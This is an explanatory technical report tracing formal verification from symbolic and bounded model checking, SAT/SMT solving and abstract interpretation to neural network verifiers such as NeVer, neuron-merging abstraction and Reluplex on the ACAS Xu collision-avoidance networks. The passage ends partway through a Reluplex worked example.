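# From symbolic model checking to the verification of neural networks

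## How programs are verified symbolically, and what changes for a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with the help of a program, that hardware or software has a stated property in every situation it can meet, including those nobody thought to test. The methods were first developed for digital circuits, communication protocols and ordinary programs. From 2010, and in larger numbers from 2017, researchers applied them to neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters that a training procedure fits to examples. A network is easier to verify than a program in some respects, but much harder in one, because usually nobody has written down what it should do.

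### States, and how many there are

Model checking treats a system as a finite set of states connected by transitions. A state is a complete snapshot of the system (for a circuit, the value of every memory bit), and a transition leads from one state to a possible next state. The property to prove is written as a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The model checker explores the system's runs and either confirms that the property holds or returns a run that violates it. Clarke and Lerda, in *Model Checking*, trace the method to Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and, independently, to Queille and Sifakis in 1982.

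*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A register holds three bits, x[0], x[1] and x[2]. At each step, the new x[0] is the old x[1], the new x[1] is the old x[2], and the designer intends the new x[2] to be 0. After three steps, all bits should be 0, whatever the register held at the start. The corresponding property in temporal logic is "eventually all bits are 0".

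A system with three bits has eight states, and a program can list them all and follow every transition between them. Each additional bit doubles the number of states, so 100 bits give about 10³⁰, too many to store in a table. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, call this the state explosion problem. They point out that parallel components are a common cause, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. The size of the state table usually kept early model checkers from handling realistic systems.

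### Sets of states as formulas

The remedy is to represent a set of states by a formula that is true of exactly those states, instead of listing them. If the three-bit register starts with arbitrary contents, all eight states are possible, and the formula is simply "true". After one step the formula is x[2] = 0, which holds in four states. After two steps it is x[1] = x[2] = 0, and after three steps only the empty register remains. For a register of 100 bits, the formula after one step is still "the last bit is 0". It stays the same size, though it now describes 2⁹⁹ states instead of four.

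A model checker that works this way needs a data structure for formulas. The binary decision diagram, or BDD, made the method practical. Randal Bryant had published efficient algorithms for BDDs in 1986, and *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) used them to represent sets of states and the transitions between them. A BDD is a flowchart for evaluating a yes/no formula. The 1992 journal version of the paper includes the BDD for "(a and b) or (c and d)". The root tests a. If a is 1, the next node tests b, and if b is also 1, the result is 1. If either test fails, the path leads to the same node for c, because the rest of the evaluation doesn't depend on which test failed. The result is then 1 if c and d are both 1, and 0 otherwise. This BDD needs only four test nodes, while a truth table for the same formula has sixteen rows.

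The saving depends heavily on the order in which the diagram tests the variables. With the order a, c, b, d, the same formula needs six nodes. With ten pairs instead of two, an order that keeps each pair together needs 20 nodes, while one that tests all the first members before any of the second needs 2,046, because the diagram then needs a separate branch for every combination of the first members.

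For a fixed variable order, each formula has exactly one BDD, so a program can tell at once whether two formulas describe the same set, a test that model checking uses constantly. To find all reachable states, the algorithm starts from the empty set and repeatedly forms the union of the initial states with all successors of the current set, until the set stops changing. The final set is called a fixed point. If the register starts at 111, the rounds produce {111}, {111, 110}, {111, 110, 100} and {111, 110, 100, 000}, and the next round adds nothing. States outside the final set, such as 101, can never occur. Each round handles the whole set in one operation, and in a finite system the process must end.

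Burch and colleagues tried the method on a family of small processor pipelines. The circuit reads two operands from a file of four registers, combines them, and writes the result back, with a bypass so that the next instruction can use the result immediately. The specification requires that, if no stall occurs, the destination register receive the exclusive-or of the two source registers three clock cycles later and all other registers keep their contents. With 12 bits per register, the circuit had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. An 8-bit version took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. More importantly, the BDD for the transitions grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because Burch and colleagues grouped the variables by bit position and only a few control and carry signals pass from one position to the next.

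They also acknowledged that BDDs improve nothing in the worst case, and that the diagram for a multiplier would quickly become unmanageable because much more information has to pass between bit positions. According to Biere (2003), several major hardware companies began using the method for quality assurance in the following years, with memory as its main bottleneck.

### Bounded model checking

Biere and his co-authors replaced the diagrams with a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. They fixed a number of steps, k, and wrote a formula that can be made true exactly when a counterexample of length k exists.

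Suppose the shift register has a fault, and a 1 enters at x[2] where a 0 should. With k = 2, the formula has nine variables, one for each of the three bits at each of three moments. One part of the formula requires the second and third states to follow from their predecessors under the faulty wiring. Another requires the register not to be empty at any of the three moments. Since the register might still become empty later, a third part requires a transition from the last state back to one of the three, so that the states represent a run that goes on forever. Setting all nine variables to 1 satisfies the formula. In this run a full register stays full, so "eventually empty" is false.

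SAT solvers could need far less time and memory than BDDs. Biere and colleagues checked, one output bit at a time, that a sequential 16-by-16-bit multiplier gives the same result as a reference circuit. The standard BDD model checker took about twelve hours on the seventh bit and had not finished the eighth after seventeen hours. An improved version used more than a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. One SAT tool checked all sixteen bits in under 18 minutes with at most 5 megabytes, while another took between six and seven hours. The circuits were not typical, because Biere and colleagues had picked examples on which BDDs do badly.

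Without a limit on how long a counterexample might be, the method cannot prove that none exists. If there is none of length 10, there may still be one of length 11. The same paper reports a test on a circuit that gives several users exclusive access to a shared resource. No such limit was known for the circuit, so the test showed only that it has no counterexample of length 5 or 10. When a fault was planted in the design, the solvers found it in about a second. In principle, a sufficient bound always exists. For simple properties such as "this state is reachable", it is the system's diameter, which is the largest number of steps in a shortest path between any two states. However, the diameter is hard to compute, and the easy substitute, the total number of states, is 2ⁿ for n bits.

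### How a SAT solver searches

Most modern SAT solvers descend from DPLL, a procedure developed by Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland in the early 1960s. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) restates it as a handful of rules. The input is a list of clauses, each containing several alternatives, at least one of which must hold. If all but one of a clause's alternatives have failed, the solver sets the last one true (unit propagation). If no clause forces a value, the solver picks a variable and tries a value for it (a case split). If all of a clause's alternatives have failed, the solver goes back and tries the other value.

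The improvement that mattered most for later uses is learning from failure. Suppose the clauses amount to these four conditions:

- p implies q
- r implies s
- t implies not u
- u, or not t, or not q

The solver tries p, which forces q. It tries r, which forces s, and then t, which makes u false, so the fourth condition fails. The choice of r and the resulting s did not cause the failure, because q and t cannot both hold, whatever r is. The solver therefore adds the clause "not q or not t" to its list, jumps back over r, and sets t false directly under p. Plain backtracking would undo only the choice of t and continue searching under r. The added clause stays in force and can keep the solver from repeating the mistake later in the search.

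None of this removes the exponential worst case, but many practical problems turned out to be far from it. Barrett (2019), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, traces the improvement in solvers to about 2000 and to Chaff, a Princeton solver that was orders of magnitude faster than its predecessors. By 2006, Nieuwenhuis and his co-authors described industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses as solvable.

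### From yes/no variables to arithmetic

Programs compute with numbers, and translating every number into bits is often clumsy. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) lets the formula contain statements from a background theory. Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, names linear arithmetic over the integers or the real numbers as the leading case. For example, "either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0" is a formula in linear arithmetic.

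The usual design, which Nieuwenhuis and colleagues call DPLL(T), combines a SAT engine with a theory solver. The SAT engine treats each arithmetic statement as a yes/no variable and searches for an assignment that makes the formula true. The theory solver then checks whether the chosen statements can all be true at once, so it only needs to handle lists of statements without any "or". If they can't, it returns a new clause that rules out the conflicting combination, and the SAT engine continues the search with that clause added.

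Their example uses equalities. The engine has set b = c, f(b) = c, g(f(c)) = a and a ≠ g(b) to true, among many other statements. These four are compatible as yes/no variables but contradictory as statements about equality, because b = c gives f(c) = f(b) = c = b, hence g(f(c)) = g(b), and so a = g(b). The theory solver returns the clause "at least one of these four is false", which excludes every assignment that contains the four. It could also have returned the negation of the whole assignment, but that may run to thousands of statements and excludes almost nothing beyond that assignment.

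Two refinements in the paper become important later for neural networks. First, the theory solver can check the assignment while the engine is still building it, so an early contradiction rules out every way of completing that assignment. If 10 of 40 cases have been decided, one contradiction rules out 2³⁰ combinations. Second, the theory solver can report consequences of the assignment before a contradiction arises. For example, if x ≥ 3 already holds, then x ≥ 0 holds too, and the engine need not split on it.

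### Abstract interpretation, and refinement when it is too coarse

Classical model checkers need a finite number of states, but a program with loops and unbounded numbers has infinitely many. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* starts from the point that program correctness is therefore undecidable (no algorithm settles it for every program), so some approximation is necessary. Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave this approximation a mathematical theory in 1977. The program is run on simple shapes that each enclose a set of values. The simplest shape for one number is an interval.

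Suppose a program sets x to 0 and adds 1 as long as x < 100. At the top of the loop, an interval analysis first finds x in [0, 0], then in [0, 1], then in [0, 2]. To avoid a hundred such rounds (or endlessly many in other programs), the analyzer uses widening, which replaces the growing upper bound with infinity and gives [0, ∞). This interval is larger than necessary, but it includes every value x can take there. One more pass through the loop, with the test x < 100 taken into account, shrinks it to [0, 100]. At the exit x must also be at least 100, so the analyzer can conclude that x is exactly 100 without executing the loop.

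Interval arithmetic can cause false alarms. Suppose x lies in [0, 10] and the program divides by x − x + 1. The divisor is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent and computes the interval [−9, 11]. Because that interval contains 0, the analyzer must warn of a division by zero that cannot happen.

Later comparisons of tools use the terms "sound" and "complete". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a genuine counterexample. The interval analysis is sound but incomplete. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introductory page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, explains that undecidability rules out complete tools for programs in general, though tools with very few or no false alarms exist for particular families of programs and properties.

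In 2000 Edmund Clarke and four colleagues published counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a way to repair an approximation that is too coarse. For example, a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 6, and the property to check is that it never shows 5. A simplified system merges the eight possible values into a low block, 0 to 3, and a high block, 4 to 7. The low block leads to the high block, which contains 5, so the model checker reports a violation. Replaying the counterexample on the real counter gives 0, 2, 4, and no 5. The counterexample is spurious because it exists only because the high block lumps 4 and 5 together. The method then splits the blocks where the replay failed, here into even and odd values, and checks again. Even values lead only to even values, so the property holds. The same four blocks would work for a 32-bit counter. If a replay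 succeeds, the counterexample is real and the method has found a fault.

### Which properties people proved

The successes depended on the algorithms, but also on having properties that somebody could state. Cousot (2000) recalls that the first specifications for abstract interpretation were simple safety conditions such as the absence of run-time errors. A run-time error is a division by zero, an access beyond the end of an array or an arithmetic overflow. The programming language's definition determines what counts as a run-time error, so the specification is the same for every program in that language and users don't have to write it. Astrée, an analyzer that grew out of the Cousots' school, proved this property for Airbus flight-control software. The proof rules out this entire class of failures in a large program that people depend on, though it doesn't show that the aircraft flies well.

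Microsoft's SLAM checked device drivers, the software that connects a printer or a disk to the operating system, against short rules about how a driver must call the system. For example, a driver may not acquire a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. SLAM reduced the driver to a program with only yes/no variables, checked that program, and refined it whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious. People who knew the operating system could write each rule once and apply it to every manufacturer's drivers.

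The specifications for the hardware examples were equally easy to obtain. The pipeline had to do what its one instruction was defined to do, and the multiplier had to give the same results as another multiplier. In all these cases, the desired behavior was defined exactly before verification began.

### A network as a program without loops

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden layer takes the vector h from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple function to every component of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), the rectified linear unit:

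z = W·h + b, and then h′ = max(0, z).

The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training determines W and b, and the verifier treats them as fixed. A ReLU is inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0, and active when its input is positive, in which case it outputs the input unchanged. Both rules give 0 when the input is 0.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. The task is to determine whether any allowed input breaks the condition. Such an input is called a counterexample. Both the set and the condition are usually linear inequalities, such as "each pixel stays within 0.01 of its value in this photograph" and "the score for 'stop sign' remains the highest".

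The smallest network that shows the difficulties has one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, the first term is x and the second is 0, and when x is negative, the first is 0 and the second is −x, so f(x) = |x|. An example query is whether f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. This is obviously true, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights.

Written as a program, the network is three lines long:

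```
h1 = x  if x > 0  else 0
h2 = -x if -x > 0 else 0
y  = h1 + h2
```

Any feed-forward ReLU network unfolds in this way into multiplications, additions and one "if" per ReLU. There is no loop and no memory that survives from one run to the next. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ paths through the program, and on each of them the network is a plain linear function. The example has four:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs in [−1, 1] on this path | f(x) |
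|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x |
| active | active | x = 0 only | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 only | 0 |

An SMT solver can handle this problem almost as it stands. Each ReLU becomes an "either … or" of the form given earlier, and the solver searches for an x in [−1, 1] with h1 + h2 > 1. The SAT engine chooses which ReLUs are active, and the theory solver checks the resulting linear inequalities. Here it finds a contradiction on every path, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. Reluplex, a 2017 SMT solver for a set of collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu, took broadly this approach.

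The argument works for every ReLU network. There are finitely many paths, each gives a finite list of linear inequalities, and algorithms exist that decide whether any such list has a solution over the real numbers. Sound and complete verifiers are therefore possible for ReLU networks, though not for programs in general. Computers run networks on rounded numbers, which is a separate problem. Bounded model checking also works better on feed-forward networks, because they have a known number of layers, while the number of steps in a program may be unknown. The remaining difficulty is the number of paths. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, so a search is feasible only if it can discard them in very large batches.

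Abstract interpretation transfers just as directly. With x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 1], hence y in [0, 2]. This proves f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x) ≤ 2 in one pass, with no case split, but it does not prove f(x) ≤ 1. The corner h1 = h2 = 1 is a spurious counterexample. Like the false alarm over x − x + 1, it arises because the intervals do not record that the two values depend on the same x.

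Refinement helps here too. If we split the input range at 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 throughout [0, 1] and the first outputs 0 throughout [−1, 0], so y lies in [0, 1] on both halves. The split works because it fixes whether each ReLU is active or inactive on each half. Over the full range each ReLU could be either, so it is called unstable there. A ReLU that is stable over the whole input region needs no case split, so the difficulty in practice depends on the number of unstable ones, which tends to grow with the size of the region. The first verifier for neural networks, NeVer (2010), already relied on abstraction refinement to verify a small network that models a robot arm.

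Much of the older machinery is of little use for a feed-forward network. "Always" and "eventually" describe runs that unfold over time, but the network gives one answer and stops. Widening makes the analysis of loops terminate, and the network has no loops. BDDs represent yes/no functions and already handled the multiplier poorly, while a network layer consists of multiplications and sums of real numbers. Temporal questions return when a network controls a machine, since each output then changes the next input, but they concern the network together with the machine and its surroundings.

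The specification is the part of program verification that carries over least well to neural networks. A programming language defines what counts as a run-time error, and an operating system sets the rules its drivers must follow. The corresponding generic errors hardly arise in a ReLU network, which has no divisions or pointers, and their absence would be little evidence that its answers are right. For an image classifier, one would like to prove that it answers "stop sign" for all pictures of stop signs and for no others. Nobody can write the set of such pictures as a list of inequalities, which is why the network was trained on examples. A verifier can instead be given a single picture, a small distance around it, and the requirement that the answer stay the same within that distance, a property known as local robustness.

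## NeVer, 2010: abstraction refinement on a robot-arm network

A network that predicts a length is easier to specify than one that recognizes stop signs, because its permitted answers form an interval. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella tested their verifier, NeVer, on a property of this kind. In 2001, Zakrzewski had published an analytical method for checking a network's accuracy, but Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, count NeVer as the first work in which an algorithm did the verification in their survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018).

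### The network and its property

The PUMA 500 is an industrial robot arm with six rotating joints. The network takes the six joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis, in meters from the center of the workspace. Training on 141 examples from a simulator took 0.64 seconds. In all of them, the tip was within 0.35 m of the center, the region that Pulina and Tacchella considered safe.

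To estimate the network's accuracy, they left out one example at a time, trained on the other 140 and compared the prediction for the omitted example with the simulator's output. The root mean square error was 2.4 cm and the largest error was 12.3 cm, which they considered very satisfactory.

The network has a single hidden layer of three neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum y of the six angles plus a constant, and applies the logistic function to it:

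σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)).

The output is c₁σ(y₁) + c₂σ(y₂) + c₃σ(y₃) + d, where training determines the constants and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve has no straight pieces, so a verifier can't reduce it to linear inequalities with a case split, as it can with a ReLU. No algorithm decides all formulas that contain such functions, so some approximation was necessary.

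The property is that the output stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit h for every combination of joint angles in the allowed ranges. Unlike local robustness, it covers the network's whole input domain.

### Boxes around the curve

The logistic curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any stretch of width p. NeVer cuts the horizontal axis into stretches of width p and covers the curve over each one with a box of height p/4, whose bottom edge is at the curve's value at the left end. With p = 0.5, the box over the stretch from 1 to 1.5 extends from 0.731 to 0.856. The curve only reaches 0.818 there, so the box contains values that the neuron never produces for inputs in that stretch.

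The boxes replace the curve with statements such as "if y₁ lies between 1 and 1.5, then the neuron's output lies between 0.731 and 0.856". NeVer passes these combinations of linear inequalities to HySAT, an existing solver for logical formulas with arithmetic. HySAT searches for allowed joint angles at which the simplified network's output could fall outside the interval from l to h.

If HySAT finds no counterexample, the property holds for the real network too, because the boxes contain everything the real neurons can do. Otherwise, HySAT returns a small range for each joint angle, and NeVer runs the real network on the midpoints of these ranges. If the output is out of bounds, the counterexample is real and the search ends. If not, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts the next round with narrower and flatter boxes. For any single input, the boxes leave an uncertainty of at most (p/4)(|c₁|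 + |c₂| + |c₃|) in the output, so a smaller p brings the simplified network closer to the real one.

In the refinement method for programs, a spurious counterexample shows where the simplified system is too coarse, and the method adds detail there. NeVer uses only the fact that the counterexample is spurious, and shrinks the boxes along the whole curve for all three neurons. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call their method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided.

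### What NeVer proved about the arm

Pulina and Tacchella started with the desired bounds of ±0.35 m, widened them until NeVer found a proof, and then looked for the tightest bounds it could still prove.

| Bounds on the output | Result | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 m | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.450 m | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.550 m | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
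| ±0.600 m | safe | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.650 m | safe | 1 | 0.80 s |

The network can therefore predict a position more than 55 cm from the center, although its training examples all lay within 35 cm and it had seemed accurate to within a few centimeters. The bounds NeVer could guarantee were 64% wider than desired.

Verification takes the most effort when the bound to be proved is close to the network's true limit. A bound of ±0.6 m is loose enough to prove with the coarse boxes of the first round, where p = 0.5. For ±0.575 m, NeVer had to reduce p in ten steps to about 0.19.

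Starting with a small p would avoid the repeated rounds, but the formula would be larger and take much longer to check. Pulina and Tacchella checked the easy bounds of ±0.65 m at three levels of precision on a network with three hidden neurons. With p = 0.5, the formula had 599 variables and 2,501 clauses, and HySAT took 0.13 seconds. With p = 0.05, it took 30 seconds. With p = 0.005, the formula had 50,774 variables and 443,400 clauses, and HySAT ran for about 27 hours.

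The number of combinations explains much of this growth. Suppose the weighted sum in each neuron can vary over a range of 10. With p = 0.5, each neuron has 20 boxes, so three neurons have 8,000 combinations of boxes. With p = 0.05, they have 8 million. Twenty neurons at p = 0.5 would have about 10²⁶.

### Repairing the network

Pulina and Tacchella also thought that spurious counterexamples, which violate the bound only in the simplified network, might reveal inputs on which the real network performs poorly. The first one found in the check of the ±0.575 m bound supported this. The real network placed the tip at 0.484 m, while the simulator placed it at 0.17 m, an error of 31 cm.

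Pulina and Tacchella added this input to the training data, with the simulator's answer, and trained a new network. NeVer proved that the new network's output stays within ±0.4 m. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one random input added instead. The tightest bounds for these ranged from ±0.47 m to ±0.6 m. Adding a second spurious counterexample tightened the bounds to ±0.355 m, compared with ±0.4 m to ±0.56 m for ten new random additions. Both times, the spurious counterexample gave tighter bounds than any of the random inputs, but the experiment covered only one arm and one set of training data. Pulina and Tacchella had no precise explanation for the effect, and they report that adding one example can also loosen the provable bounds.

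Usually no simulator is available to provide correct outputs, since the network would be unnecessary if one were. The automated version of NeVer therefore labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output and retrains the network in every round. This output is within the bounds, since the counterexample would otherwise be real, but it may still be wrong. The automated version reached bounds of ±0.45 m, 28% wider than desired, and failed at ±0.425 m.

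A blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, raises two objections to the case study. The first is that clipping the output would keep it within the required range without any proof. The second is that the task doesn't require a network, because the position of the tip follows from the joint angles by geometry. The first objection shows how weak the property is, since a network that always outputs 0 would satisfy it. But clipping wouldn't make the answers correct either. At the weak spot above, it would change 0.484 m to 0.35 m, still 18 cm from the true position. The search for a proof did find that spot, which the accuracy estimate had missed.

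### Twenty neurons

To find out whether better solvers would allow larger networks, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the leading SMT solvers of the time on verification problems of this kind. The solvers could handle only networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons. Leofante and colleagues also put the limit of these early attempts at tens of neurons, and note that image classifiers such as AlexNet have millions of parameters.

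They conclude that general-purpose solvers hardly scale to such networks. Researchers have therefore either limited what they use these solvers for or built special ones for neural networks. A third possibility is to give the solver a smaller network.

### Merging neurons

NeVer simplifies the function inside each neuron but keeps all the neurons. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) instead merge neurons of a ReLU network to build a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's for every allowed input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, neither does the original's.

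A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

The property to prove is y ≤ 5.5. In all three neurons, a higher value raises the output. A merged neuron therefore takes the largest of the three weights for each input, here 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and it counts three times in the output:

y′ = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

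The inputs are never negative, so y′ is never below y. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, y′ is 6, which breaks the limit. The original network gives 5 for the same input, so the counterexample is spurious.

The method now compares the merged neuron with each of the originals on this input. The merged neuron has the value 2, and so do the first and third neurons, but the second has the value 1. The method therefore splits off the second neuron:

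y″ = 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

The highest value of y″ is 5, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three. The counterexample determines which neuron to restore, so the refinement is guided in a way that NeVer's was not. The process must also end, because after enough splits the network is equivalent to the original and no spurious counterexamples remain. NeVer has no such final round, because the boxes around a curve can always be made narrower.

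In most networks, raising a neuron's value can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. Elboher and colleagues first replace such a neuron with up to four copies, which have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing connections among themselves, so that each copy affects the output in only one direction. Splitting neurons doesn't change what the network computes, but it can make the network four times as large. The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200. Merging can then reduce them to at most four neurons in each of the six hidden layers, or 24 in all. When the merged copies lower the output, the new neuron takes their smallest weights instead of their largest.

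Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, an SMT solver for neural networks, with and without this method, and allowed 20 hours per query. They first checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou solved 35 of the 90 queries alone and 58 with merging. On the queries that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds (almost 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds. The networks on which the merging version reached its answer averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, including inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues presume that these larger networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

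The second experiment was less favorable to merging. It consisted of 900 local robustness queries, for 20 inputs on each network, in which every input value could change by up to 0.1. Marabou alone solved 893, and the merging version solved only 805. On those 805, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, with networks of 104 neurons on average. The medians differ by a factor of almost 600, compared with about 60 in the first experiment, but the time saved is only about 15 seconds.

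### Freezing neurons, and choosing what to refine

When two neurons have very different weights, merging them can raise the output far too much. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, give a small example in which merging raises the output from 5 to 15. Their tool, NARv, can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. For a neuron that raises the output, the constant is an upper bound on its value. In their example, freezing one neuron gives an output of 7 instead of 15.

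Freezing would also help with the three-neuron network above. The second neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), is at most 1. Replacing it with the constant 1 and merging the other two neurons gives 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 1. The maximum is again 5, so a single neuron is enough to prove y ≤ 5.5.

NARv chooses at each step whether to merge or freeze, depending on which loses less accuracy. It also needs at most two copies of each neuron during preparation, rather than four. Undoing the steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network whose output is no longer always above the original's, so NARv records which steps depend on which others.

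Liu and colleagues tested NARv on ACAS Xu and on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). In the best cases, it reduced verification time by 86.3% with Marabou as the solver and by 78.0% with Planet, another exact solver. It was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the tool of Elboher and colleagues.

Guidance from the counterexample doesn't always help. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, added it to NeVer2, the successor to NeVer. NeVer2 encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle, or splits the ReLU into its active and inactive cases where it needs more precision. The triangles may allow a forbidden output without showing which input leads to it, so NeVer2 has to search for a suitable input by random sampling. It then chooses which neurons to split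 by the size of their triangles and their influence on the network's output for that input. In tests on ACAS Xu, the guided version did no better than the earlier algorithm.

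## Reluplex, 2017: an SMT solver for the ACAS Xu networks

General-purpose SMT solvers could handle networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) built the ReLU into the solver and proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and have been the field's standard test case since.

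### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu compares the course of its own aircraft with that of another one, the intruder. Every second it reports "clear of conflict" or advises a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its advice depends on seven variables:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
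- the speed of the aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the designers produced the advice by treating collision avoidance as a decision problem under uncertainty and computing a score for every advisory in every situation on a fine grid. The table filled hundreds of gigabytes. The designers then removed grid points where the scores vary smoothly, which left 120 million situations with five scores each and still took over 2 GB.

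Modern hardware holds 2 GB easily, but certifying a new computer for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted to use the computers already on board, where anything under about 120 MB would fit. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters approximated the table in 2.4 MB, but evaluating it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders nearby, the system may need hundreds of evaluations within a second.

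Julian and his co-authors therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that the split, a response to hardware limits, also made the networks easier to verify.

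In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about the same with the final version of the networks (1.451 in 10,000) as with the table (1.472 in 10,000). However, a program can check every entry in the table one by one, but it can't do this for every input to a network, because the inputs can be any real numbers. Katz and colleagues wanted a proof because simulations can't rule out a bad advisory between the tested points.

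### Why existing solvers got stuck

When each ReLU is encoded as a disjunction, an SMT solver's theory solver has no information about a ReLU until the SAT engine picks one of its two cases. In a network with 300 ReLUs, the engine often has to pick many cases before it reaches a contradiction.

Solvers for mixed-integer programming, which handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, run into a similar problem. Here each ReLU gets a switch s, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and a very large constant M turns the conditions on and off:

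y ≤ M·s and y ≤ x + M·(1 − s).

If s = 0, the first condition forces y to 0, and if s = 1, the second keeps y from exceeding x. Other inequalities set the lower limits on y. Such solvers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. But with M = 1,000 and s = 0.5, y can be as high as 500 when x is 0. Solving this easier version therefore reveals almost nothing about the network, and the solver has to start splitting the problem into cases.

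### The simplex method

Without the ReLUs, a network is a list of linear equations, and the simplex method decides efficiently whether such a list has a solution within given bounds. It first turns every inequality into an equation and a bound. For example, x + z ≥ 3 becomes s = x + z with s ≥ 3. The variables on the left of the equations are called basic, and their values follow from those of the variables on the right.

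The method keeps all equations true and corrects one out-of-bounds variable at a time. An update directly changes a variable on the right side of the equations, which also changes the basic variables that depend on it. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the method first performs a pivot, which rewrites the equations so that this variable changes places with one on the right.

Suppose x and z can each be at most 1, while s = x + z must be at least 3. All three start at 0, so s is too low. A pivot gives x = s − z, and an update sets s to 3, which raises x to 3, above its limit. Another pivot gives z = s − x, and an update lowers x to 1, which raises z to 2, also above its limit. To lower z, the method would have to lower s or raise x, but both are already at their limits, so no solution exists. In verification, this means there is no counterexample.

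### Letting the two sides of a ReLU disagree

Simplex lets variables violate their bounds temporarily and corrects them later. Katz and colleagues extended this approach to ReLUs in Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex". Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it, and lets f differ from max(0, b) during the search. It first corrects all bounds with ordinary simplex steps, and only then picks a pair where f differs from max(0, b) and repairs it by changing b or f. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, Reluplex returns to the simplex steps. Once all bounds hold and f equals max(0, b) for every pair, the values describe a real run of the network, and the input is a counterexample.

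The example in the paper uses the network with two ReLUs from the beginning of this report, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Katz and colleagues describe its output as identical to its input, but the equations give |x|, which equals x for the inputs in the example. The query is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, and the search starts with every variable at 0.

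| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
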